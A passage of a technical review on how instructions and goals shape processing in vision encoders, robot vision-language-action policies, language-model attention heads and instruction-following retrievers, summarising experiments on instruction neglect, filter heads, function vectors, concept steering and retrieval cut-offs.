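SteerViT's extra layers and training might have improved its features regardless of the prompt, so good retrieval alone does not prove that the prompt is responsible. A control experiment repeated the retrieval test with the description of a different object, chosen at random. SteerViT's accuracy dropped by 48.3 points, while CLIP's and SigLIP's hardly changed. SteerViT's prompt passes the test for a goal signal, because changing the prompt changed the features while the image stayed the same.

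The same control shows how a mistaken goal affects perception. SteerViT still scored about 47.7 per cent, slightly more than DINOv2 without a prompt, so on average the wrong goal removed the benefit of having a goal but did no further harm. Results varied by scene. In bathrooms SteerViT fell to 44.4 per cent, below DINOv2's 54.8, whereas in suburban scenes it stayed well above DINOv2. SAM3's score dropped further, from about 93 per cent to 28, not far above guessing. Its features seem to retain little about objects that the prompt does not mention. That suits a system whose goals are always right, but a milder effect is safer where users may ask for the wrong thing.

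### Robots that move without a goal

A written goal can also have no effect. The clearest examples come from vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. Researchers usually test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, where the leading ones succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx", and the arm made almost the same movement. It reached for the usual spot even after they had removed the bottle. These were individual examples, but measured success rates also fell sharply, often to zero, when the researchers moved objects or changed the task.

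Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a review with experiments of its own, measured when this happens. They kept the starting scene fixed and swapped in the instruction for another task that was possible in it. In one group of LIBERO tasks, a single scene serves ten goals, so only the instruction identifies the task. In another group, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so the layout identifies it too. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a version of an open robot model, and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence:

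| Test | Only the instruction identifies the task | The layout also identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped instruction: OpenVLA-OFT does the new task | 97% | 0% |
| Swapped instruction: π0.5 does the new task | 97% | 28% |
| Nonsense or empty instruction: OpenVLA-OFT does the intended task | 10–13% | 97–100% |
| Nonsense or empty instruction: π0.5 does the intended task | 7–12% | 62–72% |

OpenVLA-OFT can thus follow instructions, but only in scenes where training made them necessary. When the instruction was nonsense, the model performed a default task, such as turning on the stove. This was sometimes the intended task, which accounts for the 10 to 13 per cent in the third row.

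A short calculation explains why an instruction can become unnecessary. Let A be the action, L the instruction and V the image. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the image is known, cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image:

I(A; L | V) ≤ H(L | V)

If ten instructions are equally common in one scene, H(L | V) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the instruction can determine the action. If each layout always comes with the same instruction, H(L | V) is 0, and a policy that ignores the instruction can fit the training data as well as one that follows it. In a pilot experiment in *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6 per cent of trials across 24 simulated tasks, only slightly below the 47.8 per cent it reached when trained with them. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT*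 that robot data also pair a long series of images and movements with one instruction, so the images are far more varied than the text.

This argument explains why training permits neglect, but not how much neglect will result. On the tasks where the layout gave the answer, π0.5 still did the new task in 28 per cent of trials when the instruction was swapped. It did the scene's usual task in 30 per cent and neither in 42 per cent. Xie and Alanwar also tried to cause neglect by painting a square in every training image, coloured according to the task. The policy still followed a conflicting instruction 92 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent without the square. Their explanation is that the base model could already use the instructions, so it did not need the square during training. Inspecting the training data can therefore reveal a risk of neglect, but only a test of the finished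 policy can establish whether neglect occurs.

Familiar objects can also draw the robot away from the one it should fetch. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies on new instructions in familiar scenes, and the policies succeeded in 20.0 per cent of trials on average. When the researchers removed the object used in each scene's original task, success with the same instructions rose to 40.0 per cent. The policies could evidently follow the instructions better than their first results suggested.

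### Right words, old place

A policy may respond to a changed instruction without using it to perceive anything. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* by moving the target as well as changing the request. Three of the six policies they tested went to the scene's original target whatever the instruction said. The other three, including π0.5 and its predecessor π0, mostly went to where the requested object had stood during training, because they had learned to associate its name with that place.

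In π0.5, attention from the object's name followed the object to its new position, but the arm usually went to the old one. The instruction can influence this model's movements by two routes. The action tokens can attend to the instruction directly, or they can attend to image tokens that the instruction has changed. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn in 200 trials with moved targets. The arm reached the right object 29 times with both routes open, never when the image tokens could not attend to the instruction, and 64 times when the action tokens could not attend to it directly.

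The words therefore helped by changing how the model processed the image, but did harm by selecting a remembered movement. With the objects in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm reached the target in 199 of 200 trials. An ordinary test would have missed the problem because both routes sent the arm to the same place.

### When the words replace the image

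Models that answer questions about pictures tend to neglect the image. In one study that Xie and Alanwar review, a large share of answers on twelve benchmarks stayed the same when the image was severely blurred or even completely obscured. Xie and Alanwar suggest that training favours whichever input best predicts the desired output. In robot data that is often the image, but in question answering it may be the text, since "yellow" is a good guess for a banana's colour even without seeing the photograph.

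Their own tests on six vision-language models found a less extreme bias. In one test, a picture showed a marker on a ruled line while a sentence gave a range for its position, and the two disagreed slightly. All six models correctly relied more on the picture when it was clearer or the sentence was vaguer, but they adjusted by only 11 to 82 per cent of the ideal amount. Between 39 and 78 per cent of the answers repeated the midpoint of the stated range.

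In another test, the researchers recoloured photographs so that, for example, a banana was purple. They asked the models either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or the same question with "object" in place of "banana". On clear pictures, the models reported the colour shown 64 to 79 per cent of the time, but they did so 4 to 9 percentage points less often when the question named the object. So a prompt that directs a model to an object can also bias it towards how such objects usually look. Neutral wording is safer when the goal is to find something unusual, such as a fault in a product.

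### Restoring the effect of an instruction

The most direct remedy for instruction neglect is to break the link between scene and task in the training data. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real robot with 20 demonstrations of each scene's usual task and zero, one or two of each alternative. They tested four alternative tasks, with ten trials each. The model succeeded in 3 of the 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 with one of each and 22 with two. Two extra demonstrations per task made a large difference, though the trials were few.

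Fang and colleagues also developed a correction for policies already in use. It computes one action with the instruction and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

action = action without instruction + ω × (action with instruction − action without)

When ω is 1, the policy is unchanged. The tests on π0.5 used an ω of 1.5, and a separate model trained on images alone supplied the action predicted without an instruction. With new instructions in familiar simulated scenes, the robot touched the requested object in 46.3 per cent of trials instead of 30.8, and completed the task in 21.7 per cent instead of 13.2. On the real robot, combining the method with the two extra demonstrations raised successes from 22 to 30 out of 40. The method nearly doubled memory use and made each response take 1.7 times as long, and too high an ω made the movements less accurate. It also helps little when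 the instruction barely changes the model's action. OpenVLA-OFT completed only 2.1 per cent of the new tasks even with an ω of 3.

Zhang and colleagues object that this method strengthens every effect of the instruction, including its tendency to draw the model towards remembered places. They instead amplify the effect the instruction has through the image and subtract its direct effect. On tasks with moved objects, this raised the rate at which π0.5 reached the target from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent, and its success rate from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent, without further training.

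*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) changed the training itself. It trained a classifier to identify the task from the image features, while training the vision component to make the classifier fail. This kept changing the visual clues to the task, so the policy came to rely on the instruction, which stayed the same. The method was tested on two tasks, each paired with a particular camera angle in training. With the angles swapped, it raised π0's success from 0 to 48 per cent and cut the share of trials in which π0 followed the camera angle from 99 per cent to 0. It was less reliable on π0.5, where one of three training runs kept the shortcut and average success on the original pairings fell from 66 to 45 per cent.

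They also tried penalising attention to the image. This made the policies' internal representations depend much more on the instruction, yet π0 still followed the camera angle in 68 per cent of trials and π0.5 in 79 per cent. This result, like the finding that π0.5 attended to a moved object without reaching for it, is a reason not to judge a goal's effect by attention weights alone.

Giving the instruction more influence can also weaken the model's use of the image. Xu and colleagues compared π0.5 with *LangForce*, which trains actions to be informative about the instruction. On one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks, *LangForce* succeeded in 48 per cent of trials when the task was changed, compared with 1 per cent for π0.5. When objects were moved, it succeeded in only 11 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for π0.5. Xu and colleagues' own method first trains the component that produces movements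 on images alone and adds instructions later. It succeeded in 62 per cent of trials on each of these two tests, but its average over all task groups was only 27 per cent.

### Four goals for one image

A builder can check for both kinds of neglect with a small experiment. The builder picks an image or scene that allows at least two goals, keeps it fixed, and runs the system with the right goal, a wrong goal that names something else in the scene, an empty goal and a nonsense string. Repeating each run several times shows how much the results vary by chance. Recording which object the system selected, as well as whether it completed the task, is useful because a robot may choose correctly and then drop the object.

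| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The wrong goal redirects the system to the object it names; empty and nonsense goals produce a default | The goal has an effect |
| All four goals give the same result | The image alone determines the result, however high the success rate |
| The wrong goal makes the system fail at both tasks | The goal has some effect, but conflicts with a habit tied to the scene |
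| The nonsense goal gives a different result from the empty one | Any text disturbs the system, so compare the right goal with nonsense as well as with no text |
| The system reports the named object even when it is absent | The words override the image |

If the wrong goal does redirect the system, the tester can move the object named in that goal and run the test again. A system that still goes to the old position is using the words to recall a place. For a model that answers questions, the tester can repeat the right goal with a blank image. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the picture to produce it.

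## How an instruction directs processing inside a language model

A language model receives its instruction and the text it should work on as one sequence of tokens. To act as a goal signal, the instruction has to change how the model processes the other tokens. It can do this only through attention, because no other operation in a transformer moves information between positions.

### From an instruction to a query

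Most language models work from left to right, so each position can take information only from itself and earlier positions. Each position has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. Attention heads compute their queries, keys and values from this list.

Suppose a prompt lists a peach, a hammer and a scooter, then gives the instruction "find the fruit", and ends with "Answer:". The model produces its answer at the final colon. In earlier layers, heads at the colon gather information from the instruction and add it to the colon's residual stream. When a head in a later layer multiplies that stream by its query matrix, the resulting query reflects the instruction. Changing the instruction to "find the tool" therefore changes the query, even though the matrix stays the same.

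The keys of the three items do not change, because the list comes before the instruction and cannot take information from it. The table shows both cases with invented numbers. Each key has one entry for fruit and one for tools. The query is (1, 0) for fruit and (0, 1) for tools. The table omits the division by √d to keep the arithmetic short.

| Item | Key | Score for "find the fruit" | Weight | Score for "find the tool" | Weight |
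|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| peach | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.02 |
| hammer | (0, 4) | 0 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.95 |
| scooter | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

The head passes on mostly the peach's value in one case and mostly the hammer's in the other, and later layers turn that into an answer. The values are also the same in both cases, and the instruction changes only how much of each reaches the colon.

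### Moving a criterion between prompts

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found heads that behave much like this in Llama-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and called them filter heads. Their main method was activation swapping, or activation patching. The experimenter records an internal quantity while the model runs on one prompt, substitutes it for the corresponding quantity during a run on another prompt, and checks whether the output changes.

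In a typical trial, one prompt asked for the fruit in a list, and another asked for the vehicle in a different list that also contained a fruit. The researchers copied the queries from the end of the fruit prompt into the vehicle prompt without changing its wording. If those queries carry the criterion "is this a fruit?", the model should now pick the fruit from the second list.

Swapping the query of a single head often had little effect, because other heads compensated. The researchers therefore used 1,024 examples to train a procedure that selects a small set of heads whose queries they could swap together. For the task of choosing an object by its type, the procedure selected 79 heads, fewer than 2 per cent of the total. Swapping these heads' queries made the model choose the item that fitted the transplanted criterion in 86.3 per cent of trials. Swapping the queries of the same number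 of randomly chosen heads never had this effect.

The same heads also transferred the criterion for a person's profession in 83.6 per cent of trials and for nationality in 50.4 per cent, but for whether a word rhymes with another in only 4.1 per cent. The method still worked in 80 per cent of trials when the first list contained nothing that fitted the criterion, so the queries were not just carrying the answer from the first prompt. Adding the queries for two criteria, such as fruit and vehicle, made the model select an item that met either one 65 per cent of the time.

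To test the keys, the researchers transplanted the fruit query and then also swapped the fruit's key with that of an unrelated item in the same list. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78.3 per cent of trials. This supports the distinction in the table: the query represents what to look for, and the keys represent what each item is.

To see whether the model needs these heads, Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped them from bringing information from the list to the end of the prompt. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, and its accuracy at choosing the right item fell from 100 to 22.5 per cent. Doing the same to random heads left accuracy at 99.6 per cent. But when they repeated the experiment on two other tasks, using heads selected for those tasks, accuracy stayed at 89.8 per cent for counting the matching items and 98.6 per cent for saying whether there were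 any. The model must have another way to apply a criterion in those tasks. The lists were short, so the experiments don't establish that filter heads do the same job in a long contract.

### When the instruction comes first

If the instruction comes before the list, each item's representation can include information from it. The model can then check each item while reading the list and store the result as a kind of "match" flag in that item's representation. At the end, the model only has to find the flag.

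Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by replacing each item's representation with one from a neutral text with the same word but no question. This removes any flag but keeps the item's ordinary meaning. Accuracy fell to 46.1 per cent when the question came first, but only to 96.1 per cent when it came last. In another experiment, they added a flag by copying an item's representation from a prompt in which that item had been the right answer. When the question came first, the model tended to choose the flagged item even though it met neither of the criteria in use.

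The order of the instruction and the items therefore determines where the goal acts, much as the choice between early and late fusion does in a vision model. When the instruction comes last, the model has already encoded the items without it, and the instruction selects among them. Putting the instruction first can change how the model encodes the items, which is closer to changing perception. The two mechanisms can operate together, since queries taken from question-first prompts still transferred their criterion to question-last prompts in 39.8 per cent of trials.

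Llama-70B answered correctly 99.3 per cent of the time with either order, so none of this was visible in its answers. The difference could still matter to a developer, because putting the document first has the same trade-off as late fusion. The document's encoding can be reused for every instruction, but it is not tailored to any of them.

### Heads that copy from a long text

Many instructions ask for a fact buried in a long document. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that retrieve such facts, using the needle-in-a-haystack test. They inserted a sentence, such as a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco, into a long unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answered. A head counted as copying a token if, while the model was writing that token, the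 head gave the most weight to the same token in the inserted sentence. The head's retrieval score was the share of the inserted sentence that it copied.

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 such tests on each of several models from four families. Only 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1 on average, the threshold for a retrieval head, and 45 to 73 per cent scored zero. Disabling the top 50, about 5 per cent of all heads, cut every model's test score to below 50 per cent, while disabling random heads did much less damage. A model without its retrieval heads still wrote fluently but made up a different recommendation.

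Disabling retrieval heads also hurt performance on questions about recent news articles, lowering the F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by as much as 23.1 per cent. Step-by-step reasoning, in which a model has to keep referring back to the question and its earlier steps, got worse too. Disabling the heads made little difference when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

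Further training seems to reuse these heads. Their scores in chat versions and other descendants of a model correlated at more than 0.8 with those in the original, compared with less than 0.1 between unrelated families. Models therefore acquire this ability to select from a text before anyone trains them to follow instructions.

These experiments show that the heads carry information to the answer, but they provide less evidence about how the question determines which information is carried. Each inserted sentence had its own question, and nobody asked a different question about the same text. The surrounding passages were also irrelevant, so there was little else the heads could plausibly have retrieved. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score used to identify these heads counts only exact copying, so it may miss heads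 that help a model paraphrase or reason about a passage. It also cites evidence that heads chosen this way do not generalise well across subjects. The scoring method remains in use, for example in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026).

### Carrying the task itself

A model also needs to represent what to do with the material it selects. Given the word "hot", it might have to supply the opposite, a French translation or the capitalized form. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a list of numbers taken from a few attention heads can make a model perform such a task.

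The experiments in "Function Vectors in Large Language Models" used prompts that contained pairs of words, such as a word and its opposite, followed by a new word for the model to pair. The researchers averaged each attention head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the pairs to obscure the task, replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. To get a task's function vector in GPT-J, an older open model with 448 heads, they added up the average outputs for that task from the ten heads with the largest effects across tasks.

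They then added the vector to the residual stream at the end of new prompts. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks.

| Model | Word alone | Word alone, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed a sentence that began to explain a word's usual meaning with the word's opposite 0.3 per cent of the time without the vector and 67.7 per cent with it. Adding the vector in a late layer had much less effect, which suggests that it starts a procedure in later layers rather than simply containing the answer. These figures cover only words that the models already got right after seeing ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector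 can trigger.

The tasks here came from examples, and a written instruction may not produce the same vectors. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that swapping the queries of the heads behind function vectors transferred a search criterion in only 0.2 per cent of trials. But a function vector consists of heads' outputs, so those heads may still play a role in the task.

Later studies have extended and qualified the finding. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds heads for building function vectors without testing each one, by selecting those whose output on a task differs most from their output on ordinary text. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective vectors form mainly at the colons just before an answer is due. It also reports failed attempts to get function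 vectors to work without examples in the Gemma 3 models. If such vectors form only when needed, they differ from the sustained prefrontal activity in Miller and Cohen's theory. A language model may not need to hold a task continuously while it can still attend to the text that set the task.

### Telling a model what to think about

An instruction can also concern something that should not appear in the output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Anthropic's Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". For comparison, Lindsey also told them to write the same sentence and not think about the word. Because the output was the same in both cases, it could not explain any difference in the models' internal activity.

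To measure that activity, Lindsey first obtained a concept vector for each word by recording the model's activity on a prompt about the word and subtracting its average activity over many other prompts. Lindsey then calculated the cosine similarity between the activity being measured and the word's vector, which is how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Vectors for unrelated words provided a baseline.

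Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as the direct instruction. Other sentences that mentioned the word in a positive or negative way produced a much smaller difference or none, so positive or negative wording alone does not explain the result. Most models still represented the word above baseline when told not to think about it, and the strength varied widely between words and sentences. Lindsey also found that the gap between the two instructions was typically larger in older, less capable models. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation faded to baseline by the last layer, which is consistent with the word not affecting what they wrote.

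Asking a model whether it followed such an instruction would be a poor check. In a related experiment, Lindsey inserted concept vectors into models' activations and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. Even with the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested the same idea on newer Claude models, with a different measure and a condition without any instruction. For each word in a model's vocabulary, their "Jacobian lens" estimates the direction in the residual stream that, averaged over 1,000 prompts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. They looked for words whose directions were active while the model was writing something else. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied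 a sentence about a crooked painting after an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits, and "orange" was the top word in several layers. In another, an instruction to work out 3² − 2 while copying activated "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

Without an instruction, the target almost never appeared. With an instruction to think about it, the target appeared on a substantial fraction of trials, generally a larger one in larger models. With an instruction to ignore it, the rate was much lower but still above zero. The criterion for words and sums was generous, since a trial counted as a success if the target ranked first at any layer and any position. Mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, and "don't think about" suppressed it less well than "ignore". Because part of the difference between thinking and no instruction comes from mentioning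 the word, the difference between thinking and ignoring is better evidence of control.

### The same passage under different questions

Gurnee and colleagues also changed the question that came before a passage while keeping the passage the same. This resembles what Lindsay calls covert attention, in which a person shifts attention without moving their eyes.

The model was given a passage that called for an adjective next, and was asked either for the next word or for that word's part of speech. Words for "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage when the model was asked for the part of speech, and at none when it was asked for the next word. It still supplied an adjective as the next word, so it was using the grammatical information in both cases. The question affected whether that information took a form the model could report.

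In a further test, the model either continued a passage whose lines were roughly equal in width or stated how many characters a line contained. When it continued the passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, yet it broke the line in about the right place. When asked for the length, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions. The researchers swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The stated length changed to 65, but the line break did not move. They found the same pattern across eleven passages.

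A concept can also be active without affecting the current task. In passages written in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model was naming the language, naming an author who wrote in it, or just continuing the text. Replacing the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed the language the model named and changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

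Such exchanges do not always work. In 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, replacing the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanges of countries, months, animals and numbers across 16 kinds of question succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so an exchange may fail because the concept was poorly measured, not because it was absent. Both this study and Lindsey's are Anthropic research on its own models, although Gurnee and colleagues have released code for applying the lens to open models.

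### Why attention weights are weak evidence

Looking at which tokens get the most attention can't replace these experiments, partly because a weight shows how much of a token's value a head takes, but not what the value contains. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token with the value (0, 0) and 0.1 to a token with the value (10, 0). The output is (1, 0), which comes entirely from the token with the small weight. In practice, models often put much of their attention on the first token of a text, where it has little effect. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval heads mostly attended to this token when a model was making up an answer.

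Attention weights can also understate an instruction's influence on the answer. The final position may attend little to the instruction but still receive information from it through other positions. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, separates this indirect influence from direct influence and concludes that attention weights alone are a misleading measure of what reaches the hidden state.

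The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output is older than present-day language models. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights in text classifiers often did not match other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that finding alternative weights for one prediction at a time does not show that a trained model would have arrived at them, and that the answer depends on what one expects of an explanation. Their objection is fair, since a set of weights can be part of how a model reached its answer even if other weights would have led to the same one. But attention weights from a single run cannot show whether an instruction had an effect, because that depends on what would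 have happened without it.

Causal tests address this question directly. Disabling a component shows whether the model needs it for a task, and inserting its activity from another run shows whether that activity is enough to change the result. Sen Sharma and colleagues selected attention heads by the effect of swapping their activity between runs, and only afterwards found that these heads attended to the items that met the criterion. The attention weights are a fair guide in that case only because the swaps had already confirmed what the heads do.

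These tests have weaknesses. Disabling a component may seem harmless because others take over, or may do harm simply because it disrupts the model, so the comparison with random components is necessary. Inserting activity can also put a model in a state that never arises in ordinary use, as Lindsey acknowledges about the experiments with injected concepts. Swapping activity between two natural prompts that differ only in the instruction reduces this risk but does not remove it.

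### Turning up the instruction

If a model neglects an instruction, a developer can increase the attention the instruction receives. The best-known method is PASTA, which Qingru Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023. The user marks part of the prompt, and in selected attention heads PASTA scales down the attention to everything else, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The model needs no further training.

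The same change can be described as adding a constant b to the scores of the instruction's tokens before softmax. Suppose an instruction has 20 tokens in a context of 2,000, and all the scores are equal. Its share of the attention is then:

share = 20eᵇ / (20eᵇ + 1,980)

The instruction receives 1 per cent of the attention when b is 0, 2.7 per cent when b is 1, and 16.9 per cent when b is 3. Scaling everything else down to a hundredth is equivalent to setting b to about 4.6, which gives the instruction half of the attention and so halves what remains for the material. The developer faces the same kind of trade-off as Luo and colleagues did when they varied the strength of a visual goal.

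Xiang measured some of the drawbacks of boosting attention to an instruction, using a boost that grows with the length of the text because prompts tend to lose influence as text gets longer. A mild boost made models follow instructions better, but it also slightly increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and caused models to repeat the instruction in their answers. The repetition plausibly results from giving more weight to the instruction's tokens, since their values carry its wording as well as its meaning. The growing boost tended to help in longer conversations, but no more than a constant boost of the same average size. The benefit seems to come from the extra attention itself, so a developer can start with the simpler constant boost.

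Adding a vector to the residual stream doesn't take attention away from the material, but the vector can also be too strong. When Lindsey injected concept vectors too strongly, Claude Opus 4.1 gave incoherent answers even to unrelated yes-or-no questions. For either method, a developer choosing the strength should measure how often the model complies, how well it uses the material, and how often it repeats the instruction.

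## Retrieving documents and memories according to a goal

A language model can attend only to text in its context. When the material is too large to fit, such as a company's archive or months of an agent's past work, another part of the system has to choose what the model receives, a step called retrieval. A goal can have a harsher effect during retrieval than inside the model, because the model never processes what retrieval leaves out.

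The usual method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers. An encoder turns each document into a single embedding, and the system stores these embeddings in an index. When a query arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding with the same number of entries. The system scores every document by the dot product of its embedding with the query's, then passes the k highest-scoring documents to the model. Many systems scale each embedding to a Euclidean length of 1, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine similarity.

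A goal can enter this process at several points. The user can put it in the wording of the query, or the builder can give the query encoder a separate instruction, such as "find passages that answer this question". A re-ranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each candidate document, can reorder a shortlist. A rule can also determine what the system stores.

As Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues explain in *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026), normally only the query receives the instruction, so that one index can serve many tasks. Late fusion in a vision model makes the same trade-off. A re-ranker works more like early fusion, but it can only reorder documents already selected by a method that uses less compute.

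### What a cut-off does to a low weight

An invented example shows why the choice of k matters. A maintenance archive has two records about a pump. Record A has detailed instructions for replacing a seal. Record B covers the repair more briefly but includes a warning to release the pressure first. Each record has one number for repair content and one for safety content, and the goal supplies a weight for each.

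| Record | Repair, safety | Score with goal weights (1, 0) | Score with goal weights (0.3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| B | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.6 | 0.88 |

With k = 1, retrieval for the repair goal returns only A, so the model never receives the warning. Transformer attention would have given B some weight, though less than A, but the cut-off excludes it entirely. If safety is added to the goal and the weight on repair stays at 1, B ranks above A only when the weight on safety exceeds 0.5, so a safety weight of 0.4 gives the same result as ignoring safety.

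Setting k to 2 would return both records, but a real archive may have hundreds of repair notes that score higher than B. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) measured how much missing such records can hurt an agent's performance, in 128 episodes with the open model Qwen3-235B. When retrieved records replaced all but the last two exchanges of the transcript, the agent completed none of the episodes and made 157 omissions. When the researchers added the same kind of retrieved records to the full transcript, the agent completed 67 per cent and made 4 omissions. Retrieval was therefore useful as a supplement to the transcript, but not as a replacement for most of it.

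### Can a retriever follow instructions about relevance?

Until 2024, tests of retrieval hardly ever checked whether an instruction changed the results. Weller, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FollowIR*, built a test from the detailed guidance that professional assessors use to judge search results. They made each set of guidance stricter, so that roughly half of the relevant documents no longer qualified, and checked whether those documents fell in the ranking. For a document that moves from rank R to rank R′, the score is:

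p-MRR = 1 − R/R′ if the document falls or stays in place, and R′/R − 1 if it rises

A document that falls from second place to eighth scores 0.75, and one that wrongly rises from eighth to second scores −0.75. Published results multiply the average by 100, and 0 means that the instruction had no net effect. Most of the embedding models scored around zero or below. OpenAI's largest embedding model scored −2.7, although it tied for the highest ordinary ranking score in the study. Weller and colleagues found that models were treating the instructions as keywords. This would mean that an instruction to leave out construction costs could attract documents about them. Their own re-ranker, trained on such instructions, scored 12.2.

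*Promptriever* (Weller, Van Durme and colleagues, 2024) brought an embedding model close to that level by changing the training data. It added a specific instruction to each of about 490,000 queries and used a language model to write passages that matched the query but failed the instruction. For example, a query might ask for a type of volcanic eruption, and the instruction might also require an account of how the volcano forms. A passage that only names the type would then count as wrong. The resulting model scored 11.2 on p-MRR, compared with −3.1 for a model built on the same base, and performed about as well on ordinary searches. Adding instructions without these counterexamples did not work, because a model could ignore the instructions and still do well in training. Robot policies ignore their instructions for the same reason when the scene already identifies the task.

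More recent models do well on exclusions but badly on instructions that reverse a relation. In *When Direction Matters*, Wu and Zhang (2026) had retrievers choose between the same two documents for the same query under opposite instructions. Some pairs of instructions named different attributes, such as teenage or adult readers. Others swapped what to include and exclude, such as pricing information without safety warnings and then the reverse. The hardest pairs reversed a relation, with one instruction asking for a document stating that A causes B and the other for one stating that B causes A. A retriever succeeded on a pair only if it chose correctly under both instructions and, for exclusions and relations, under a reworded version of each.

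| What the instructions change | Guessing | Average of seven retrievers, template text | Average of seven retrievers, natural text | Best re-ranker, template text | Best re-ranker, natural text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute | 25% | 98.6% | 94.3% | 100% | 100% |
| What to include and exclude | 6.3% | 92.3% | 67.9% | 100% | 100% |
| The direction of a relation | 6.3% | 1.5% | 8.4% | 29.2% | 47.0% |

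On exclusions in natural text, the retrievers scored from 15 to 100 per cent, and Promptriever was still the best. The test had only 20 such pairs, so small differences mean little. The template passages may also have been unusually easy, because each one stated what it left out, which real documents seldom do.

The near-total failure on relations occurs because the instruction often shifts the scores too little to change which document ranks first. Suppose that a retriever scores document A higher than document B by an average of b across two instructions, and that each instruction shifts the difference by r towards the right document. A then leads by r + b when A is the right document, and B leads by r − b when B is. If b is 0.05 and r is 0.03, the leads are 0.08 and −0.02, so the retriever returns A both times. It can get both right only if r is greater than the size of b. In the four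 models that Wu and Zhang analysed, the instruction pushed the scores in the right direction but not far enough in 29 to 37 per cent of cases with template text and 46 to 59 per cent with natural text. A measure that counts only whether the retriever gets both right misses this effect.

Training can strengthen the effect. Wu and Zhang trained a 4-billion-parameter retriever on five kinds of relation and tested it on a sixth. Its success rose from 0 to 92.5 per cent on template text and from 9.9 to 70.1 per cent on natural text. A 0.6-billion-parameter model reached only 35.7 per cent on template text and 13.5 per cent on natural text.

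Myntti and colleagues found that even a simple instruction to retrieve the answer to a question may have very little effect. Ordinary tests don't reveal this because the collection contains only answers, so the passage most similar to the question is likely to be right. They gave eight models about 50 instructions, and one of the best for a leading model was a string of random letters. They then added a paraphrase of each question to the collection. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B had ranked the right passage first for 72.4 per cent of questions, but now did so for only 1.4 per cent because it usually returned the paraphrase. Adding unrelated questions instead lowered the share only to 68.5 per cent.

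The right passage was still among the top five for 77.8 per cent of questions, so retrieving more passages would have avoided most of the damage. Training with paraphrases as wrong answers raised the share of questions for which the right passage ranked first to 47.0 per cent, but the same training without the paraphrases did not help. The problem could easily arise in a support archive that stores customers' old questions alongside the answers.

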